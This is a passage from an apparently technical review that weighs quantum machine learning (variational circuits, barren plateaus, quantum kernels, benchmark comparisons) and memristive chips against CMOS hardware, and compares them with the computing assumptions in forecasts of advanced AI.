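The case for quantum memory is stronger when the question becomes known only after the data have been erased. Gülbahar (2026), in *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation*, considers sensors scattered over a disaster area. Each sensor reports a few bits and then erases them, and an aerial survey later shows which sensors are neighbours. The receiver must then estimate how often neighbours' reports differ. For *N* sensors, a quantum receiver needs a number of qubits proportional to log *N*, while any classical receiver needs at least about √*N* bits in the worst case. If the survey comes first, a classical receiver also needs only about log *N* bits, because it can choose a few pairs of neighbours and ignore the rest.

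Despite its exponential advantage, the quantum method can still be the worse choice at realistic sizes. In Gülbahar's simulations, 112 copies of the quantum register were enough for a reliable answer. With a million sensors, each copy needs at least 20 qubits, so the total is at least 2,240 logical qubits. The best classical method Gülbahar considers needs about √*N* × log *N* bits for *N* sensors. For a million sensors, that is 20,000 bits (2.5 kilobytes) before constant factors.

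*Four Ways to Stream* (2026) extends this work to requests that arrive in the middle of the data, so the computer must keep one finished quantum state ready while it builds others. Gülbahar notes that trapped-ion computers have run a streaming algorithm for a related matching problem and demonstrated an unconditional memory advantage on another communication task. Neither experiment trained a machine-learning model on real data.

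### Quantum transformers and faster training

Researchers have also tried to speed up transformers. In *Quantum Vision Transformers* (2024), El Amine Cherrat, Iordanis Kerenidis and colleagues replaced parts of a transformer with quantum circuits and trained it to classify medical images. In simulations on small data sets, it was competitive with classical transformers and used fewer parameters. They also ran it on superconducting hardware with up to six qubits. Scientific American reports that attempts with more qubits were less successful, and that groups at IBM and in Australia have also designed quantum transformers.

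In 2025, Anthony Smaldone and colleagues published a hybrid transformer for generating molecules that uses a quantum circuit to compare queries with keys in the attention step. For vectors of length *d*, the computation needed for one comparison grows with log *d* instead of *d*. In a language model, *d* is often only 64 or 128, so the saving is small. The circuit also estimates the result by repeated measurement, and needs about 10,000 runs to reach an accuracy of 1%. For *d* = 64, a digital chip computes the exact result with 64 multiply-accumulates.

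Another idea is to use Grover's algorithm to search for the few earlier tokens that matter most. Finding one among 400,000 takes about 500 search steps, or 5 seconds if each step takes 10 milliseconds. Rubin's memory can deliver all 400,000 keys, each made up of 64 16-bit numbers, in less than 3 microseconds. Longer contexts would not make the quantum version competitive soon, because its speed-up is only quadratic.

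Some researchers have proposed training classical networks on a quantum computer. Alexander Zlokapa, Hartmut Neven and Seth Lloyd showed in 2021 that training a very wide network can reduce to linear equations that a quantum computer could solve in logarithmic time. Under Aaronson's conditions, the data must still be easy to load and the answer easy to read. The method also assumes that the network's internal features hardly change during training, but language models are useful in large part because they learn such features.

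Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed a quantum version of gradient descent for larger models in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (2024). For a sparse network with *n* weights and *T* training steps, its running time is proportional to *T*² and to a power of log *n*. It requires small learning rates and training in which disturbances die away. They studied classical models with 7 million to 103 million weights and found that a quantum speed-up might be possible early in training, after most of the weights were removed.

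The factor of *T*² is a serious drawback because ordinary training time is proportional to *T*. With the batches assumed earlier, the example model trains for about a million steps, so *T*² is about 10¹². At 10 milliseconds per quantum step, training would take more than 300 years even without the logarithmic factors, compared with about two days on ten thousand Rubin GPUs.

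## Training quantum circuits as machine learning models

HHL and related algorithms need large, error-corrected machines. Most experiments in quantum machine learning instead use variational quantum circuits, which are far smaller and have gates with adjustable angles. A classical computer tunes the angles to fit data, much as it would tune the weights of a neural network. These circuits are popular partly because researchers can run them on a few noisy qubits or simulate them on an ordinary computer. *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the approach generally has no theoretical guarantees, so the case for it depends mostly on experiments. Results on ordinary data have been discouraging.

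### A circuit with adjustable angles

The simplest variational circuit has one qubit, one input *x* and one parameter *θ*:

1. The qubit starts at 0, and a gate rotates it by the angle *x*. This encodes the data.
2. A second gate rotates it by *θ*.
3. The computer measures the qubit and records +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1.
4. It repeats these steps many times and takes the average, which approaches *f* = cos(*x* + *θ*).
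5. A classical optimizer compares the average with the correct label and adjusts *θ*.

Suppose an item with *x* = 0.5 has the label +1, and *θ* starts at 1. The output is cos(1.5), or 0.07, and moving *θ* to −0.5 would raise it to 1. Larger circuits have many qubits and several layers of rotations, with CNOTs or similar gates between the layers to entangle the qubits.

The optimizer needs the gradient to know which way to move each angle. Schuld, Bergholm and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating analytic gradients on quantum hardware*, extended a method called the parameter-shift rule, which for ordinary rotations is

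d*f*/d*θ* = ½ × [*f*(*θ* + π/2) − *f*(*θ* − π/2)]

In the example, the two shifted circuits give −0.997 and +0.997, so the gradient is −0.997 and the optimizer should lower *θ*. The rule is exact because the output depends on any one rotation angle as *A* + *B* cos *θ* + *C* sin *θ*, whatever the rest of the circuit does. Shifting *θ* a quarter turn each way and halving the difference between the two outputs gives −*B* sin *θ* + *C* cos *θ*, which is the derivative.

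The large shift also makes the change in output easier to distinguish from sampling noise. An average over 1,000 runs has a typical error of about 0.03. Shifting the angle by only 0.01 each way would change the output by at most 0.02, and the noise would hide it.

### What a gradient costs

Each parameter needs its own pair of shifted circuits. For *N* parameters and *M* runs of each circuit,

runs per gradient = 2 × *N* × *M*

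With two circuit evaluations per parameter and 1,000 runs per evaluation, a model with 1,000 parameters needs 2 million runs to compute the gradient for one training example. At 10 microseconds per run, about what Willow takes for its largest benchmark circuit, this would take 20 seconds. A circuit with more parameters also has more gates and takes longer to run, so the total time grows roughly as the square of the number of parameters. *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse* (Abbas, King and colleagues, 2023) estimates that one gradient could take up to a day for a model with fewer than 10,000 parameters.

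Backpropagation computes every gradient in a neural network with about as much computation as three forward passes, because it stores the intermediate results of the forward pass and reuses them. A quantum computer can't do the same, since measuring an intermediate state disturbs it. For the example language model with 10^11 weights, the parameter-shift rule would instead need 2 × 10^11 circuit evaluations, each repeated *M* times.

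Abbas and colleagues proved that no method can match backpropagation in general if the input is an unknown quantum state and the computer handles one copy at a time. Storing several copies and measuring them together would reduce the number of quantum operations from about *N*² to about *N*, but their method needs a classical description of the state that grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

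The optimizer can also estimate the gradient with only two circuits by shifting all the angles at once in a random direction, but the estimate gets noisier as *N* grows. Coyle, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive directional gradients for parameterised quantum circuits*, average over an adjustable number of random directions. For convex problems, which have a single valley, their convergence bound gives no net saving, because a tenth as many directions means ten times as many steps. The method did better in simulations on heartbeat recordings and handwritten digits, where it trained networks with up to 60 qubits and 1,770 parameters using orders of magnitude fewer runs than the parameter-shift rule.

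### Quantum kernels

A quantum kernel avoids these gradients by using the circuit only to measure how similar two items are. The circuit encodes item *x*, then runs the encoding of item *x*′ in reverse. The kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) is the share of runs in which every qubit returns to 0. If each feature rotates one qubit and nothing entangles them, the kernel is the product over all features of

cos²((*x*_i − *x*′_i)/2)

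which is 1 for identical items. A classical computer could calculate this product easily, so proposals for a quantum advantage use more complicated encodings. To classify a new item, the model adds up its similarities to the training items, each multiplied by a weight *α*, and a classical computer finds the best weights.

Training requires comparing every pair of items. Ten thousand items make about 50 million pairs, which would take nearly six days at 1,000 runs per pair and 10 microseconds per run.

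Similarities can also vanish as the number of qubits grows. For two random angles, the cosine factor for each qubit averages ½, so the product over 30 qubits averages about one in a billion, and nearly every item looks completely unlike every other. According to *On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models* (Gil-Fuster, Gyurik and colleagues, 2024), this mainly harms predictions on new data, while training itself has no major known problem.

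Quantum kernels have a proven advantage on one artificial task. In 2021 Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme built a data set from discrete logarithms. A small version uses the remainders when successive powers of 2 are divided by 11: 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1. The first five numbers belong to one class and the last five to the other. The classes look shuffled when the numbers are sorted by size, but anyone who knows each number's position in the original sequence can separate them immediately.

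For very large numbers, a quantum computer can find that position with an algorithm related to Shor's. If discrete logarithms are hard for classical computers, no efficient classical learner can do better than guessing. However, the kernel needs an error-corrected quantum computer, and nobody has found an everyday data set with this structure.

### Barren plateaus

Vanishing gradients are a more serious problem for variational circuits than the number of parameters. *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (McClean, Boixo and colleagues, 2018) studied circuits with random angles and enough layers to scramble the qubits. In these circuits, the gradient averages zero, and its variance shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. Almost all random states of many qubits give nearly the same average for a simple measurement, so changing one gate's angle hardly changes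 the output. The optimizer therefore starts in a large flat region, called a barren plateau.

Suppose the output is the product of the +1 or −1 results from two qubits, and every adjustable gate is an ordinary rotation. For *n* qubits, the formula of McClean and colleagues then reduces to

variance of the gradient ≈ 1/2^(*n*+1)

If the computer runs each of the two shifted circuits *M* times, sampling noise adds a variance of about 1/(2*M*) to the gradient estimate. The noise is as large as the gradient when *M* = 2^*n*.

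| Qubits | Typical gradient | Runs for one parameter | Time at 10 microseconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| 20 | 0.0007 | 2 million | 21 seconds |
| 30 | 0.00002 | 2 billion | 6 hours |
| 50 | 0.00000002 | 2 × 10^15 | 700 years |

Reducing the noise to a tenth of the gradient would take 100 times as many runs. With far fewer runs than the table gives, the optimizer's steps are random.

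Gradients also used to vanish in deep neural networks, but they shrank with the number of layers, and a digital computer needs only a few more digits to represent a smaller number. On a quantum computer, halving the error takes four times as many runs. *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (2026) points out that gradient-free optimizers have an equivalent problem, because a random change of angles is exponentially unlikely to produce a useful improvement.

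These results apply to random starting points, so a well-chosen start or a more structured circuit may avoid the plateau. Even then, the optimizer can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

### Circuits without plateaus are often easy to simulate

Researchers have proved that several kinds of circuit have no barren plateau. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues argue in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2023) that the structure that prevents the plateau usually also lets a classical computer do the calculation.

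If a circuit applies three layers of gates between neighbours to a line of 100 qubits, the result of measuring one qubit afterwards can depend on at most six qubits, two for each layer. If the qubits start in a simple state, a classical computer can ignore the other 94 and track 64 amplitudes.

In the general argument, a circuit's output is an overlap between two lists of numbers. One describes the input state, and the other describes the measurement, traced backward through the circuit. Each list can have 4^*n* entries, and two unrelated lists of that length nearly always have a tiny overlap, which is the plateau. A circuit avoids the plateau if its structure confines the traced-back measurement to a list whose length grows only as a power of *n*, but a classical computer can then keep track of that list.

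Cerezo and colleagues checked eleven families of circuits and found a classical method for simulating each. For six of them, the method works for any choice of angles. For the other five, it works for most randomly chosen angles, so training could in principle move the circuit to angles where the simulation fails. If the input comes from a quantum experiment, a quantum computer may have to measure it first, but the training can then run on a classical machine.

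The gates in the 60-qubit networks of Coyle and colleagues never change how many qubits are in state 1. If that number is one, the state has 60 amplitudes instead of 2^60, which is why a classical computer could simulate the training.

Cerezo and colleagues base this on a survey of cases and do not claim a theorem. They construct an exception based on cryptography, which they call highly contrived. Gil-Fuster and colleagues went further and proved, under similar assumptions, that some layered circuits can be trained by gradients on tasks where no efficient classical learner matches them. They also point out that a classical computer unable to simulate a circuit might still match its predictions with a different model, and that only the predictions matter for machine learning.

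The argument was still open in November 2026. Xie, Szpankowski and Grama (2026), in *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable*, give a new test for plateaus and point out that passing it does not make a circuit easy to simulate. But they claim no quantum advantage, and classical computers can simulate every plateau-free example in their paper. Exceptions exist, but nobody seems to have found one that suits photographs or text.

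Some researchers now aim for a polynomial speedup rather than an exponential one. *Quantum Machine Learning for Industrial Applications* (2026) uses circuits that classical computers can simulate in polynomial time, because a quantum computer might do the same work in fewer steps. If simulating *n* qubits took *n*^6 steps, simulating 100 qubits would take 10^12, so a quantum computer could still save many steps. But the reduction would have to be large enough to offset the quantum computer's slower gates, as in the earlier break-even calculations.

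In *Cautious optimism for deep parameterized quantum circuits*, Kempkes, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2026) trained simulated eight-qubit circuits on small classification and regression tasks. Errors on new data peaked when the number of parameters roughly matched the number of training values to fit, then fell again as the circuits grew. Large neural networks behave the same way. The result depends on the circuits being trainable, and the largest circuits did not necessarily do better than the small ones.

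### Comparisons with classical models

The literature before 2024 reported performance much more favorably. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) found 55 relevant papers that used the word "outperform". About 40% of them claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three found that it did not.

Selective publication alone could produce such a record. Bowles and colleagues imagine 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best. The quantum models score 0.55 on average, but the published ones average 0.74, above the classical models' 0.65.

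They then ran their own comparison, with 12 well-known quantum models and 160 small data sets. They simulated circuits of up to 18 qubits without noise. Standard classical models did best overall in all three groups: neural networks, kernel methods and convolutional networks. The quantum models did particularly badly on the task that should have been easiest, separating two classes with a straight boundary.

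Removing the entangling gates often left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Without them, a circuit is a set of separate qubits that any computer can simulate. The best quantum neural network, a hybrid with classical layers, lost no accuracy, though two others did get worse. It is hard to attribute a model's accuracy to quantum effects when removing the entangling gates does not reduce it.

*Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) reached a similar conclusion after comparing seven pairs of quantum and classical models. Five pairs classified noisy 4 × 4 images as horizontal bars or vertical stripes, and two learned to turn a string of six zeros into six ones. The quantum models used four simulated qubits for the images and six for the strings. Yu and colleagues deliberately kept the classical models small, which should have favoured the quantum ones. The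 table shows six of the pairs, with accuracy for the images and the share of successful attempts for the strings.

| Task and type of model | Quantum | Classical | Quantum training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, neural network | 95.0% | 98.1% | 22 times longer |
| Images, support vector machine | 90.6% | 95.6% | 11 times longer |
| Images, convolutional network | 81.9% | 82.5% | 20 times longer |
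| Images, recurrent network | 77.5% | 85.0% | 31 times longer |
| Strings, policy gradient | 88% | 100% | 346 times longer |
| Strings, Q-learning | 94% | 100% | 180 times longer |

The training times mostly reflect how slow it is to simulate qubits, so they are weak evidence about real quantum hardware. Each result also comes from a single random seed, so the small differences are unreliable.

Yu and colleagues see two strengths in the quantum models. First, the quantum convolutional model raised fewer false alarms than the classical network. The published rates fit a test set of 160 images, on which the quantum model raised 7 false alarms and missed 22 images, while the classical network raised 12 and missed 16. The quantum model therefore made one more mistake in total, and with a stricter threshold the classical network might also have raised fewer false alarms and missed more images.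 Second, the quantum Q-learning model had only 66 parameters, compared with 422 for the classical model. But the task has an obvious solution, changing each 0 to a 1, and they did not compare the quantum model with a classical model that had 66 parameters.

Quantum models do no better on more realistic data. Ivezic's *Quantum Machine Learning in 2026* describes a December 2025 comparison by Sheoran and colleagues on five data sets. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classical methods, performed best on three, a random forest on one and a quantum support vector machine on one. The variational circuit scored 14 to 23% on a three-class problem where guessing would give about 33%.

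### Claims of an advantage on ordinary data

In September 2025, HSBC and IBM reported one of the most discussed positive results. They passed bond-trading data through an IBM quantum processor and fed its outputs to classical models, whose test scores were up to 34% higher than without the quantum step. Ivezic points out that a noise-free simulation of the circuit gave no improvement, so the benefit seems to come from the hardware's errors. The result is weak evidence for quantum computing until someone repeats the experiment and compares it with a classical program that adds similar random distortions to the data.

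A quantum annealer works by slowly changing the forces between its qubits rather than by running a sequence of gates. The qubits start in an easily prepared state and tend to settle into a low-energy arrangement of +1s and −1s. The user sets the forces so that low energy means a good answer, as in the Max-Cut problems that have also been run on memristive chips. In machine learning, the answer might be which of many weak classifiers to combine into a strong one.

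In 2017, Alex Mott and colleagues used a D-Wave annealer to train a classifier to pick out signs of the Higgs boson in simulated collision data. The classifier performed about as well as the methods physicists already used and had some advantage when training data were scarce. Simulated annealing, which solves the same kind of problem on an ordinary computer, did comparably well, so the advantage came from how they posed the problem and not from the quantum machine.

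The theoretical case for quantum advantage is stronger for generative models, because quantum computers can already sample from distributions that seem very hard for classical computers to sample from. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025) stresses that a useful advantage also requires learning the distribution efficiently from data. Cerezo and colleagues suggest that some models can avoid the demanding step of computing gradients on a quantum computer by training on a classical computer and using the quantum computer only for sampling.

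The right baseline depends on what the model generates. If the data came from a quantum circuit, a quantum model has an advantage, and the question is whether any classical program can imitate the data. For pictures and text, the baseline must be the generative models already in use, which no quantum model has come close to matching.

### Learning from quantum data

The proven advantages are in learning about quantum systems. Suppose a sensor or experiment produces copies of an unknown state of *n* qubits, and the goal is to predict the average result of every combination of the three standard measurements, X, Y and Z. A conventional experiment measures each copy separately and analyses the results on a classical computer. Abbas and colleagues cite a proof that this takes at least about 2^*n* copies, whatever method of analysis is used.

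A quantum computer can hold two copies of a quantum state and measure them together. Measuring X on a single qubit disturbs Z, and vice versa, because the two are incompatible. But across a pair of copies, the product of the two X results is compatible with the product of the two Z results. One joint measurement therefore gives information about all the combinations at once, and the number of copies needed grows only in proportion to *n*, the number of qubits. For 20 qubits, about 20 copies are needed instead of about a million, ignoring factors that depend on the precision.

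A team led by Hsin-Yuan Huang proved exponential savings of this kind in *Science* in 2022 and demonstrated a substantial advantage on circuits of up to 40 superconducting qubits. In September 2025 another group reported a larger advantage using entangled light. According to Ivezic, the group learned a process affecting 100 modes of light with about 600 billion times fewer samples than a scheme without entanglement would need.

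The classical baseline in these proofs is much stronger than in the studies of images and bonds, because it covers every possible analysis of separate measurements. But the saving is in the number of experiments, and it exists only while the data are still quantum states. Once the data are recorded as ordinary numbers, there are no copies of the states left to measure together, so the saving does not apply to text and photographs, which start out as ordinary numbers.

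*Mind the gaps* (2025) describes quantum machine learning as best suited to the physics of many interacting particles. Everyday data tend to be noisy, with little of the structure that fast quantum algorithms rely on. A quantum computer might still contribute to AI by simulating molecules or materials too complex for classical machines. The results could then be used to train a neural network that runs on classical hardware.

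## Computing assumed in forecasts of advanced AI, and what the two technologies supply

Many forecasters of advanced AI start by estimating how many FLOP it would take to train or run a system that matches people at most kinds of work, then project when a developer could afford that much computing. Those forecasting the next few years assume CMOS chips throughout. Those looking further ahead allow for new hardware but don't specify which device will provide it.

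### What the forecasts assume

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) used four methods to estimate how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does. The first adds up the operations needed to model neurons and synapses. The second scales up from parts of the nervous system that artificial systems already imitate, such as the retina. The third divides the brain's power use, about 20 watts, by Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which gives a maximum of about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. The fourth uses how much information neurons send each other. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed.

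CMOS chips have since reached both figures. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and the largest data center of 2026 has roughly a million times that speed. Memory is harder to match. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights, which is the high-bandwidth memory of about 35,000 Rubin GPUs. Carlsmith also cites a neuroscientist's point that the brain keeps memory and computing in the same place, while ordinary computers may be at a large disadvantage because they separate the two. This is the main argument for memristive arrays, but the estimate does not depend on anyone building them.

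Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 report for the same organization, Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" model, one with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, with 2020 algorithms. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the estimates run from 10^28 FLOP, based on what a brain computes between birth and age 32, to 10^41, based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra gave the most weight to three estimates for brain-sized neural networks, centred on 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million, and put the chance that someone could afford the training run at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

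Accounts differ on whether Cotra counted on new kinds of hardware. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's report leaves out new paradigms such as optical computing. But Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists optical, three-dimensional, reversible and quantum computing among Cotra's reasons for expecting prices to keep falling. Hadshar does not list memristive devices. Both accounts can be right, because Cotra extended a price trend without modelling the devices that might sustain it.

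By a rough calculation, the price trend can reach its 2050 level without post-CMOS hardware, but it would need such hardware to reach the end of the curve, a millionfold improvement over 2025. Cotra's updated figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, so a millionfold improvement would give 3.8 × 10^24. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys about 51 million joules. Even if the chips were free, they would have to perform 7 × 10^16 FLOP per joule, about 16 times the upper bound that Ho and colleagues estimated for CMOS in 4-bit arithmetic. The trend requires only a thousandfold improvement by 2050, which is well within that bound.

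Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with those of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, who took part in a 2022 tournament. The superforecasters expected computing prices to halve every 4.1 years, which gives a 68-fold improvement between 2025 and 2050, compared with a thousandfold improvement under Cotra's inputs. Hadshar attributes the long-run difference mostly to different views of how likely new technologies were to cut prices. Using the superforecasters' inputs moves the median date in Cotra's model from 2050 to about 2090, although their low spending forecasts account for more of the shift than their hardware forecasts do. Cotra called the hardware figures in the original report its least robust and trusted them only until about 2040.

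According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, Cotra's forecast has so far been close on spending and the price of computing but has underestimated progress in algorithms. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year, while Cotra expected about 1.3. Effective compute, which multiplies the amount of computing by the efficiency of the algorithms, has grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

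Tom Davidson's 2023 model started from about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and added feedback from AI speeding up software and hardware research. Astral Codex Ten reports that this moved the median date for advanced AI from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measured growth rates, the date moved to 2030. Neither forecast depends on a new computing element.

In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined whether electric power, chip production, training data or signal delays across large clusters could stop training runs from growing before 2030. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. They assumed the chips would be GPUs, with production limited mainly by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The largest run with a public estimate is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according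 to Epoch AI. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would be 400 times larger, enough to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, in less than four years.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the most detailed hardware assumptions. It supports AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Dean forecasts that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. The hardware consists of Nvidia GPUs, Cerebras's wafer-sized processors and a hypothetical in-house inference chip made on a 3-nanometre CMOS process.

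The stock of chips has grown nearly as fast as Dean expected. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports over 15 million in January 2026. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the stock would reach about 39 million by January 2027, compared with Dean's 40 million. Training runs seem further behind. Dean expected a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, to finish in February 2026. However, developers rarely publish these figures and may have trained larger models. Rubin is also slower than Dean projected, at 4 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 6.

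Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends Dean's approach to 2031, using past growth rates, supply-chain bottlenecks and announced data centers. A technology with no factories or customers would not appear in any of those inputs.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives post-CMOS hardware the largest role. It starts from current chips, which perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, and uses Epoch AI's estimate that CMOS efficiency could improve about 200-fold. Landauer's limit allows 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. If each 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits, the limit is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, more than six orders of magnitude above current chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might exceed this limit.

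The figure of 10 erasures is optimistic for ordinary logic. An 8-bit multiplier combines 64 one-bit products in dozens of adders, and most of the gates involved discard information, so the number of erasures is probably above 100. That would lower the ceiling about tenfold, leaving about three orders of magnitude beyond CMOS. Forethought does not say which device could provide them. It expects about 12 orders of magnitude from better software, far more than from any kind of chip.

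| Forecast | Computing assumed | Role of post-CMOS hardware | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 FLOP/s probably enough to run a brain-like system | none | one H100 reaches this speed |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP for training | unnamed, mostly after 2050 | price about right, software progress too slow |
| Davidson, 2023 | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms | no specific device | 2030 instead of 2043 with updated inputs |
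| Sevilla and colleagues, 2024 | 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030 | none | largest known run 5 × 10^26 |
| Dean, 2025 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP by March 2027 | none | chip stock nearly on track |
| Forethought, 2025 | physical limits, no date | about four orders of magnitude | not yet testable |

### A baseline that keeps moving

Any new device has to compete with the CMOS chips on sale when it arrives, and their supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023. The data run only to July 2026, before Nvidia had recorded any sales of its Rubin chips.

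Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. CMOS hardware is therefore improving fastest at the kind of work where the case for memristive arrays is strongest.

Part of the growth in computing power at the largest data centers comes from efficiency. The record for computing power in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The record for electric power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing power has thus grown about 3.3-fold a year and electric power about 2.3-fold, so computing per watt has improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that rate, a device that takes five years to reach the market has to be about six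 times as efficient as the chips of 2026 just to match the chips then on sale, and a chip that is twice as efficient as its competitors loses that lead in about two years.

The largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expected in June 2026 to have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. Running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, it would complete 10^27 FLOP in about 26 days. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. If the largest site's computing power kept doubling every seven months after that, the largest site of January 2030 could finish, in about five months, the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run that Sevilla and colleagues considered.

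The price of using language models has fallen much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Most of that drop must come from smaller models and better software, and new hardware would add to those gains only if it could run the same software.

### What a memristive machine would supply

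Suppose a developer needs 10^27 operations, enough for the example model with 10^11 active parameters to process 5 × 10^15 tokens. At the 21.3 TOPS/W that Tom's Hardware reports for the SK hynix and TetraMem chip, this would take 4.7 × 10^13 joules, or 13 gigawatt-hours. But at the chip's theoretical peak of 2.54 TOPS, one chip would need 12.5 million years.

| Hardware | Precision | Energy for 10^27 operations | Time on one chip |
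|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix and TetraMem, 100 MHz | 8-bit inputs, 4-bit weights | 13 GWh | at least 12.5 million years |
| SK hynix and TetraMem, 400 MHz | 8-bit inputs, 4-bit weights | 23 GWh | at least 12.5 million years |
| IBM 64-core PCM chip | analog, less precise mode | 28 GWh | 500,000 years |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4-bit | 18 GWh | 900 years |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8-bit | 37 GWh | 1,800 years |
| Nvidia Rubin | 16-bit | 160 GWh | 7,900 years |

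These figures are all best cases, with every circuit busy. Those for the memristive chips also leave out much of what a large system would need, such as links between thousands of chips.

No row for Rubin exactly matches the precision of the SK hynix and TetraMem chip. A digital chip rated at the geometric mean of Rubin's 4-bit and 8-bit efficiencies would perform about 10.8 TOPS/W and use 26 GWh. The memristive chip is twice as efficient as that at 100 megahertz, but only 1.1 times as efficient at 400 megahertz. Presumably it needs the faster clock to reach its peak speed, and so cannot reach its best speed and best efficiency together.

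It would take about 6,900 of these chips to match the peak speed of one Rubin in 8-bit arithmetic, or 13,800 in 4-bit. Storing as many 4-bit weights as fit in Rubin's 288 gigabytes would take about 1.8 million chips, because each chip has 646,000 devices and a signed weight uses two. These figures are for the chip the developers have built, and a larger chip on a newer process would greatly reduce both numbers.

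Lower energy use would also save little money compared with the total cost of the computation. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 24 GWh difference between Rubin's 8-bit figure and the memristive chip's best is worth about $1.7 million. Dean's projections for 2026 imply that 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic would cost about $750 million in total, mostly for the chips and the buildings that house them. The 160 GWh that Rubin would use at that precision would cost only about $11 million. A memristive chip that saved energy but cost more to make could easily raise the total.

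Efficiency matters more where a developer cannot get enough electricity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI forecasts data center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If the grid can supply only a fixed amount of power, hardware that does twice as much computation per joule doubles the computing available, and a developer might pay a high price for that.

### What a faster part does for the whole

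Memristive arrays speed up matrix products and leave the rest of the work as it was. If a fraction *f* of the original time goes to the part that improves, and that part becomes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

*S* = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, and it works for energy or cost as well as time.

| Share of the work that improves | Twice as fast | 10 times | 1,000 times |
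|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 91 |

In the language-model simulation by Chen and colleagues, even arrays that used no energy would cut total energy use by a factor of only 1.5 to 2. Cotra's report contains a similar estimate for price. Hadshar quotes Cotra as saying that communication makes up about 70 to 80% of the cost of a GPU, and that keeping memory closer to the arithmetic could cut the total cost by a factor of about 3. Removing communication costs would cut it by a factor of 3.3 to 5. Cotra expected this saving to come from conventional chips.

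Similarly, speeding up a single task speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools speed up engineering at a leading developer 1.6-fold but overall progress only 1.15-fold to 1.2-fold, because engineering is just one of the inputs. By Amdahl's law, these figures correspond to engineering making up 35 to 44% of the work.

The effect of a one-off speed-up on a forecast date depends on how fast everything else is improving. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, an overall speed-up of *S* brings the date forward by

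log *S* / log *g* years

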